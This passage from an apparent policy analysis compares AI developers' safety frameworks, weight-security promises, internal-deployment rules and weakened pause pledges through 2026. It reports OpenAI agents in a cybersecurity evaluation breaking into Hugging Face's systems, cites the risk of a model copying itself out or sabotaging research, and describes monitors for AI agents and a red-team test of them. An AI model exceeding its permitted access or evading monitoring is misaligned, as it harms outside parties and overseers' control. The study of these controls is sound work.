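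Detailed cards have gaps too. In a later comparison, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not chemical ones. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 had included a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. By July 2026, none of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had run a human trial of that kind on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Anthropic, the most thorough of them, had become more like the others in this respect because it did less testing. System cards had become common among the leading American developers, but the strength of the testing behind them still varied widely.

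## Weight security and internal deployment in published safety frameworks

Outsiders can test a chatbot's refusals, but not how well its developer guards the weights or supervises internal use of the model. Most public evidence on these two practices comes from safety frameworks, which record what developers promise. A developer's conduct may be better or worse than its promises.

Many developers published a safety framework, although trading-up theory implies they had little reason to, because much of a framework commits the company to ways of working that customers cannot detect in the product.

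### Which developers published a framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). By December 2025 twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The twelve are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, Cohere, Nvidia, xAI, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver from South Korea, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models.

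More than half of the twelve developers published their first framework in 2025. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements* (2025) already covered Cohere, Nvidia and xAI in March. Much of the growth therefore came before the European Code of Practice in July and California's SB 53 in September. The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is a more likely cause, though developers may also have been preparing for laws they expected.

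Four more companies joined the original 16 signatories of the Seoul pledge, and 12 of those 20 have published a framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The other two are IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

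Among the nine companies in its 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found safety frameworks at all five American or American-owned companies, but not at Mistral or any of the three Chinese companies. Mistral's home market, the European Union, has some of the strictest AI rules.

Publishing a framework is thus a process practice that spread, at least among American developers. This is hard to explain with a simple version of trading-up theory, but the cost and visibility explanations both predict it, because a framework costs little to write and anyone can see whether a company has one. The contents of the frameworks are a better test than their publication.

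### Elements that the frameworks share

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks, and the table shows seven of them. Of the other two, conditions for halting deployment appear in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development appear in eight.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
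| Weight security | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Safeguards on deployed models, a product practice, and weight security, a process practice, are almost equally common. Only Naver's framework lacks weight security. Internal deployment is not among the nine elements, although METR quotes some passages that mention it.

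A count like this doesn't distinguish a detailed plan from a single sentence. METR counts both Amazon's and xAI's frameworks as including weight security. Amazon's has nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards Amazon uses. xAI's has a short paragraph stating that the company's security is good enough to keep critical model information from a motivated attacker without state backing.

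### SaferAI's scores for security and safeguards

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measures how much detail and commitment the same twelve frameworks contain. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four areas, and another did it for the fourth, risk governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

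Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI came second with 33 percent and G42 third with 24 percent. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42 may have known better than others what the researchers would look for. The scores are low partly because the frameworks were compared with the practices of older industries, which have had decades to develop them.

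The differences between companies are more informative than the low scores. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. Even the leading framework therefore lacks much that other developers have already put in writing. The gap was widest for risk governance, which includes audits, board oversight and who makes decisions. Such a company would score 75 percent there, against a median of 20 percent.

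Two of the scores relate directly to the product-process distinction. SaferAI's "containment measures" are security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or escaping. Its "deployment measures" are safeguards against misuse of a deployed model, so they correspond closely to content safeguards.

| Developer | Security measures | Deployment safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 25% |
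| Microsoft | 49% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% |
| G42 | 34% | 30% |
| Nvidia | 30% | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% |
| Cohere | 19% | 15% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% |
| Magic | 6% | 15% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 19% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **25%** |
| **Median** | **27.5%** | **25%** |
| **Standard deviation, percentage points** | **21** | **10** |

The last three rows are new calculations from the published scores. Developers promised about as much on security as on deployment safeguards, so the large gap between product and process in the White House scores does not appear here. But their promises on security varied twice as much. This variation is measured in percentage points, so a low average does not explain the difference. Security promises still varied more without Amazon, with a standard deviation of 16 points compared with 10 for safeguards.

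Trading-up theory predicts that process practices will stay patchy, and companies' written promises on security fit that prediction better than a prediction that they will be weak. The six Forum members averaged 40 percent on security and 33 percent on safeguards, while the other six companies averaged 15 and 18 percent. As in the White House scores, the gap between the two groups was wider on process (25 points) than on product (15 points).

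Amazon may lead partly because it runs one of the world's largest cloud services and already has to convince customers that their data is safe there, so it could describe controls it had built for other reasons. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that the best security score (74 percent) was much higher than the best safeguards score (40 percent) because security teams can draw on established methods, whereas protecting a deployed AI model against misuse has no equivalent tradition. On that view, the maturity of a technique matters more than whether it concerns the product.

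The comparison probably understates what developers have written about safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, not the system cards where developers describe many of a model's protections. Developers have no similar document for security.

### RAND's security levels

Weight security also matters for product safeguards, because someone who steals a model can remove them. In its framework, Magic gives this as its reason for particularly emphasizing security, and Amazon makes a similar point in its own.

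The best-known scale for weight security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) defines five levels by the strongest attack a developer's security should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
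| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A level describes a result rather than a list of measures. Two developers could reach level 3 in different ways, and a developer with many controls might still fall short of it.

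Google DeepMind is the only developer in METR's comparison that states its security targets as RAND security levels. Magic bases its planned measures on RAND's recommendations but does not choose a level. The other developers describe attackers in their own words, list controls, or do both.

| Developer | When the promise applies | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model could add to severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | RAND level 2 |
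| Google DeepMind | The model has substantially accelerated AI research | RAND level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | The model could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | RAND level 4, to be adopted by the whole field |
| Anthropic | The model needs the company's third level of safeguards, ASL-3 | Protection against most attackers, including organised crime, terrorists, employees and untargeted state attacks |
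| Microsoft | The model poses a high risk | Protection against most criminal groups and insiders |
| xAI | Already in force | Protection against a motivated attacker without state backing |
| Magic | The model is proficient at a listed dangerous task | Protection against non-state attackers, and eventually states |
| G42 | Four levels, rising with capability | At the top two levels, protection against attempts with state support |
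| OpenAI | The model reaches "High" capability | Six kinds of control, including access management and auditing |
| Meta | The model poses a high or critical risk | Access only for a core research team or a few experts, plus protection against hacking |
| Amazon | Current practice | Encryption, isolated networks and hardware security keys for staff |
| Nvidia | The model shows frontier capabilities before release | Access only for essential staff, plus "rigorous security protocols" |
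| Cohere | Current practice | General company security, with tighter access to unreleased weights |
| Naver | – | No promise |

These promises differ even for similar dangers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and Google DeepMind's first threshold for such weapons is similar. Anthropic promised protection against organised crime and its own employees, which is close to RAND's level 3, while Google DeepMind recommended level 2. The comparison is loose because Anthropic did not use RAND's scale, and Google DeepMind's actual security may exceed its recommendation.

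Google DeepMind's level 4 recommendation illustrates the free-rider problem. It applies to a model that can do the work of Google's own AI researchers, but the company added that the whole field would have to adopt security this strong. If only one developer pays for protection against state attacks, a state can steal a similar model from a competitor.

Several frameworks also allow lower security. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind can accept less than the recommended level if its security matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. A standard that depends on competitors' security can fall when theirs does, which is the opposite of trading up.

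Few developers did well at both describing their security controls and setting targets for them. Amazon scored highest for describing its security measures but only 25 percent for setting security targets. Google DeepMind scored 63 percent for its targets but 25 percent for its measures. OpenAI described its measures in moderate detail, but Stelling and colleagues gave it 5 percent for its targets because it did not state what would count as secure enough.

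Developers wrote even less about how anyone could check their security measures. Amazon scored 50 percent for evidence that its measures would be sufficient, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of them. No other developer scored above 25 percent. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial role for outsiders in verifying security. OpenAI required independent audits for models with High capability, while Anthropic promised to develop plans for audits.

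### Frameworks that changed

Frameworks are easy to revise, so a promise from one year may not survive to the next. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. It added harmful manipulation, the risk that someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm, and it extended some reviews to internal use. But Stelling and colleagues found that it was less precise than version 2.0 in several places:

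- Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could review a model's safety. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".
- Version 2.0 stated that Google DeepMind would update its safety arguments through further testing. Version 3.0 states that it may do so if necessary.
- Version 2.0 gave doubling the historical pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 has no figure.

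The framework thus came to cover more topics, but its commitments became less precise and bound the company less firmly. This is a reason not to treat METR's counts as a measure of strictness.

xAI revised its framework in a similar way. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The change may have had another cause, but the effect was that the company never had to act on the thresholds.

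Anthropic released version 3 of its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It lists protections for unreleased weights, such as encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person, but doesn't specify a RAND level or the type of attacker these protections should stop.

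### What frameworks require before internal use

A company can use a model for months before its customers see it. During that time the model may write the company's code, run experiments and have access to sensitive systems. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that even without any outside misuse, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research.

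Few frameworks directly address internal use. METR quotes passages on it from Google DeepMind, Magic and OpenAI. The table adds Meta and G42, whose frameworks distinguish between models for release and other models.

| Developer | Date of the framework | What it covers | Assessment before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research | Yes, for those models |
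| OpenAI | April 2025 | Important agents used only internally, if they substantially advance capabilities | Not clearly promised |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | "In some cases", internal use that risks a model evading oversight | Not clearly promised |
| Magic | By March 2025 | Possible automated detection of misuse inside the company | Not promised |
| Meta | February 2025 | Stress tests of safeguards on models not considered for outside release | Not clearly promised |
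| G42 | 2025 | Deployment safeguards for external products only | Not promised |

Google DeepMind made the clearest promise. Once a model reaches one of the company's thresholds for AI research, Google DeepMind will not use it internally on a large scale until a governance body has approved a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. For models that reach its thresholds for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, the same review applies only to external deployment. That distinction makes sense if employees are less likely than the public to misuse a model. The internal rule does not cover small-scale use, and Google DeepMind decides what counts as large.

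OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, is harder to interpret. It has two capability thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open an unprecedented one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, even if it has no plans to release it. The duty is less clear for High models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a close reading of the document, concludes only that strong hacking ability would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) during large-scale internal use.

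OpenAI's later framework did not settle the question. It covers internal use only in some cases, and OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks. But California's law requires large developers to address extensive internal use in their frameworks, so they have a reason to write about it that did not exist for most of the test period.

Evidence on the timing of tests is even scarcer. The AI Safety Index asked companies whether outside testers had finished before broad internal deployment, meaning normal use by many teams. The Future of Life Institute reported that only OpenAI had disclosed the order, and that its outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The claim that only OpenAI had disclosed this is hard to reconcile with the same report's survey table, where another company answered that its outside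 tests came first.

The finding shows that outside testers could not have stopped internal use from starting, though OpenAI may have run its own tests before staff began using the model. It also illustrates a problem with ranking companies by disclosure, since OpenAI drew criticism for an answer that most of its competitors did not give.

### Signs of whether developers keep their promises

In the same survey, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and OpenAI described implementation as still in progress. Nobody outside the companies verified these answers. They also do not show which company is safest, because a company with a vague framework can implement it fully with little effort.

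Independent checks are rare. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A document review could not have found them, and a framework that promised such monitoring would have earned credit for it with or without these vulnerabilities. Anthropic showed openness by allowing the test and its publication, so the result does not mean that its monitoring was worse than that of companies that have allowed no such test.

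Outsiders sometimes cannot establish who is responsible for carrying out a framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, lists the head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but that listing does not show whether the team still exists.

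### OpenAI's disclosures after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The break-in drew news coverage to how OpenAI handles unreleased models. If the visibility explanation is right, the company should then have disclosed more about how it handles these models and tightened its practices.

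In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. It had concentrated on internal deployment of frontier models and on its leading reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so a rule that covered only everyday use by staff would probably not have applied to it.

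The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful systems that review its actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within the next 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. The company also isolated its research computers more strictly from the internet and from one another, and some training stopped while it made the changes.

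OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and it also reported delays to research. Under the cost explanation, measures this expensive should be rare, especially when they slow researchers down. OpenAI accepted the expense after a failure showed how weaker controls could harm the company, which suggests that a developer's view of whether such measures are worthwhile can change quickly.

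OpenAI also began to publish more about models that it had not released. One day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model, the company announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* had separate sections on internal deployment and on disclosing incidents.

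Disclosure of individual incidents also rose. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most were from May or June, before the break-in, so a sudden increase in misbehaviour after July cannot explain why OpenAI published them. But the company may have found some of them only when it went back through its records.

OpenAI faced other pressures besides publicity. Its governance framework had already described, in May, how staff should decide whether the law requires them to report an incident to the authorities. OpenAI had also made a limited disclosure before the break-in, when it told the Future of Life Institute about its monitoring of internal coding agents. Legal duties could explain reports to officials, but they explain a public post about gaps in monitoring less well. Hugging Face, as an outside victim, could also disclose the break-in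 itself, so OpenAI had less room to keep quiet than if the failure had stayed within the company.

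## How pledges to pause were written and weakened

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI added monitoring and paused some of its training. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in 2023 to stop developing models they could not make safe enough, and Google and Meta joined them in the Seoul pledge of May 2024. But by the time OpenAI paused, all four had loosened their promises, in several cases by tying them to what competitors did.

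A company can weaken a pledge to pause by raising the level of danger that triggers a pause, reducing the safeguards needed to avoid one, or adding exceptions.

### The original pledges

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If Anthropic could not apply the safeguards its models required, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did, although Anthropic warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

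That December, OpenAI began grading its models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. It would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. A group of senior staff would advise the company's leadership and board on these decisions.

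Under the Seoul pledge, each company set its own thresholds for severe risk and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, so two companies could sign the same text and commit to very different limits.

### Looser triggers and the first competitor clauses

In October 2024 Anthropic kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed what counted as adequate. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first version automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep running without help. The second required only more testing, because Anthropic had decided that early forms of this ability were not dangerous enough to need those safeguards. The company also doubled the longest interval between full evaluations to six months, explaining that the old schedule had favoured frequent tests over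 thorough ones. But it added a trigger for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy also had a footnote about competitors. If another developer's model passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic weakened its commitments in two smaller ways in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May, the month it released Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were a more likely route to large-scale misuse. Anthropic had to pause only if its safeguards fell short of its requirements, so lowering the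 security requirements made a pause less likely.

OpenAI rewrote its triggers in April 2025. A model with "Critical" capability would now oblige the company to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI made some of these triggers easier to reach and others harder:

- For hacking, a model no longer had to find and exploit flaws in all software. Doing so in many well-protected critical systems was enough.
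- For AI research, the 2023 example was a model that could find a way to double computing efficiency on its own. The new threshold required a superhuman research agent, or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.
- Persuasion and self-replication no longer triggered a halt at all.

AI Lab Watch judged that the new framework was not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

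The revision also added a clause about competitors. If another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its safeguards for that kind of risk. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world and limit how much its precautions could reduce it. It promised to confirm the facts rigorously first and announce any change publicly. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

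If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stopped 40 percent, OpenAI could cut its own figure to 41 percent and still be more protective than the competitor. Only OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk would prevent such a cut, and the minimum level of protection would depend on the least careful competitor.

By September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework also tied the company's security measures to those of its competitors. The framework still required an approved safety case before some releases. But the Future of Life Institute concluded that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions, and found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

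Meta, too, had promised to pause development if a model approached a specified danger threshold, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta had retreated from it. They praised Meta's analysis of how its models could cause harm, but criticised it for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving its board no power over deployment decisions.

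### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The earlier obligation to stop until safeguards were adequate is now mostly one of the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

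Anthropic's security recommendations for developers differ widely from its own plans. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers reach roughly RAND's security level 4, which means being able to stop routine operations by leading state agencies. For its own such models, it plans to complete ambitious security research projects and to log and analyse all critical AI development work. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not reach the security it considered necessary, unless a careless competitor gave it grounds to accept less.

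An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If competitors are close and all of them can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
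- If competitors are close and even one of them has weak safeguards, Anthropic does not promise to delay.

The promise therefore stops applying in the situation most like a race. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix did not cover, and described the addition as mostly a clarification.

The trigger also became narrower. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help someone make biological weapons would not by itself trigger either promise to delay. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the threshold again, so that a model does not cross it if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue rather than turn into runaway acceleration.

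Another clause works in the opposite direction by committing Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. This could spread safeguards between developers without government involvement, but only affordable ones. Anthropic also does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

Version 3.0 gave Anthropic more freedom to decide when to pause, but it also added reporting requirements. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including some models that it uses only internally. Outside experts must review a report on highly capable models if Anthropic redacts important parts of the public version.

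Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth much.

The table sets the main versions side by side.

| Pledge | Trigger | What would stop | Who decides | Role of competitors |
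|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Safeguards fall behind models | Training of more powerful models | Anthropic | Possible reason to revise the policy |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Critical risk remains after safeguards | Further development | Leadership and board, with staff advice | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risk above the company's own threshold | Development or deployment | Each company | None |
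| Anthropic, October 2024 | Required safeguards not in place | Training or deployment | Anthropic | A careless developer can justify weaker safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability without specified safeguards | Further development | Leadership, overseen by a board committee | A careless release can justify weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Dangerous capability without an approved safety case | Release, and sometimes large-scale internal use | An internal governance body | Security may match competitors' |
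| Anthropic, February 2026 | Highly capable model, in two of the three situations above | Development and deployment, as needed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They determine whether the pledge applies |

In the last row, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the company's risk report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the dangers other developers' models already pose.

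### The companies' reasons

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

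The documents support the finding most clearly for Anthropic. OpenAI's pledge is better described as weakened than voided, because the 2025 framework still requires a halt at Critical capability and its competitor clause concerns the level of safeguards.

Anthropic described its reason as a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved. The institute's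 findings include no reason from Meta.

These explanations come from companies that benefit from fewer restrictions. Anthropic also leaves out the possibility that a pause by a leading developer would pressure others or governments. But the collective action problem exists whatever the company's motives, and a pause by one developer would not apply to the others' models.

### OpenAI's partial pause

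OpenAI acted on its pledge in August 2026. It had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in. On 7 August, it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level and paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

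OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. The framework calls for a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI introduced new controls when it announced the assessment, so it could continue any activity that met them. On 18 August, it reported that many Astra workloads remained paused and that the security work had caused great cost and delay. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

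The episode shows that a developer may slow down alone, at real expense, without first asking competitors to do the same. It also shows how much depends on the company's judgment, since OpenAI wrote the new requirements and decided when it had met them. In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but two weeks before it confirmed GPT-6 Astra's rating, the revision was still only a plan. OpenAI's *Safety overview* later announced the public release of Astra, the company's first model at that level.

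### Competition, cost and legal risk

The history fits trading-up theory's prediction that process standards will stay patchy or weaken, and the competitor clauses look like the start of a race to the bottom. But in the classic version of that race, governments loosen their rules to keep businesses from leaving. Here companies loosened their own rules, and no government had offered them laxer ones if they relocated. The theory also doesn't explain why so many companies made the pledges.

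The sequence of changes does not show that one company's retreat caused the next. Anthropic was the first to warn that it might revise its pledge because of competitors' behaviour. By October 2024 its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was careless. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had one by September 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and made its promise to delay depend on what competitors were doing. The companies may have imitated one another, or each may have responded independently to the same incentives. Anthropic wrote that no competitor had yet raced ahead while it paused, so it is unlikely to have been responding to such an event.

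The disadvantage of pausing while competitors continue explains the timing better than the product-process distinction does, because a pledge to pause becomes a burden only as models approach the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their pledges as the pledges became more likely to apply. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 revision that its models had so far been too limited to pose severe risks, but that it was close to building systems that could. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months before it described Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance.

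OpenAI's pause is consistent with this explanation. Losing two weeks of training may do less harm than another break-in, especially to a company already under public scrutiny. A year-long pause while competitors kept working would be a much harder test, and none of the four companies has faced it.

Companies may also have worried that governments would hold them to their promises. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a firm promise to stop is riskier than a statement of intent. Fear of lawsuits had similarly discouraged American firms from adopting the environmental standard ISO 14001. Anthropic published its rewrite less than two months after the law took effect, and described the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

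SB 53 cannot explain why OpenAI added its competitor clause unless OpenAI anticipated the law, because California's governor signed it five months later. In May 2026, OpenAI put its legal duties in a separate document and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also states that separate compliance documents cover requirements such as SB 53's. The companies could be using this separation to limit what a court would enforce, but if it works, they have less reason to weaken the voluntary documents. No company has given legal risk as its reason for weakening a pledge. Legal risk may have affected the wording in 2026, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that companies were responding to the disadvantage of stopping alone.

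### Why a joint pause differs from stopping alone

If the problem is the cost of stopping alone, a company might accept a pause that also bound its competitors. In this invented example, two developers, A and B, choose whether to continue or pause:

- If both continue, each expects to lose 6 from the dangers of the technology.
- If only one pauses, the danger costs each of them 5, and the one that pauses also loses business worth 5 to the other.
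- If both pause, each loses only 1, from the delay.

The table gives the result for A.

| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | −6 | 0 |
| A pauses | −10 | −1 |

Developers A and B each do better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. Yet both would be better off pausing together, at −1 each, than continuing together, at −6 each. A's promise to pause "if B does" helps only if A can check whether B has paused, because B would gain by pretending to. If the business at stake were worth less than 4 instead of 5, A would prefer to pause as long as it trusted B to do the same. Developers therefore need verification most when they have the most to gain from cheating.

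Support for a coordinated pause grew during 2026. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that every such statement had demanding conditions. Several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not settle what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

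Later proposals began to address verification and measurement. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggested tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

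OpenAI concentrated on a shared limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported in November that Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the next three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. The model's "loss" is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, about 1.39 in this case. Developers could agree not to train models below a certain loss until they reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

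A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) described a series of limits, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI also promised to work toward compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

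Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Loss measures a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it skills such as writing code, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable without breaking the agreement.

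A loss limit would tie the decision to continue training to a measurable property of the model, which makes it more like a product standard than the older pledges. But customers normally use a model only after later stages of training, so they could not check its original loss through a chatbot. Competitors would still need access to one another's development work, or a trusted evaluator with that access, to verify compliance.

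## Comparing the United States, the European Union and China

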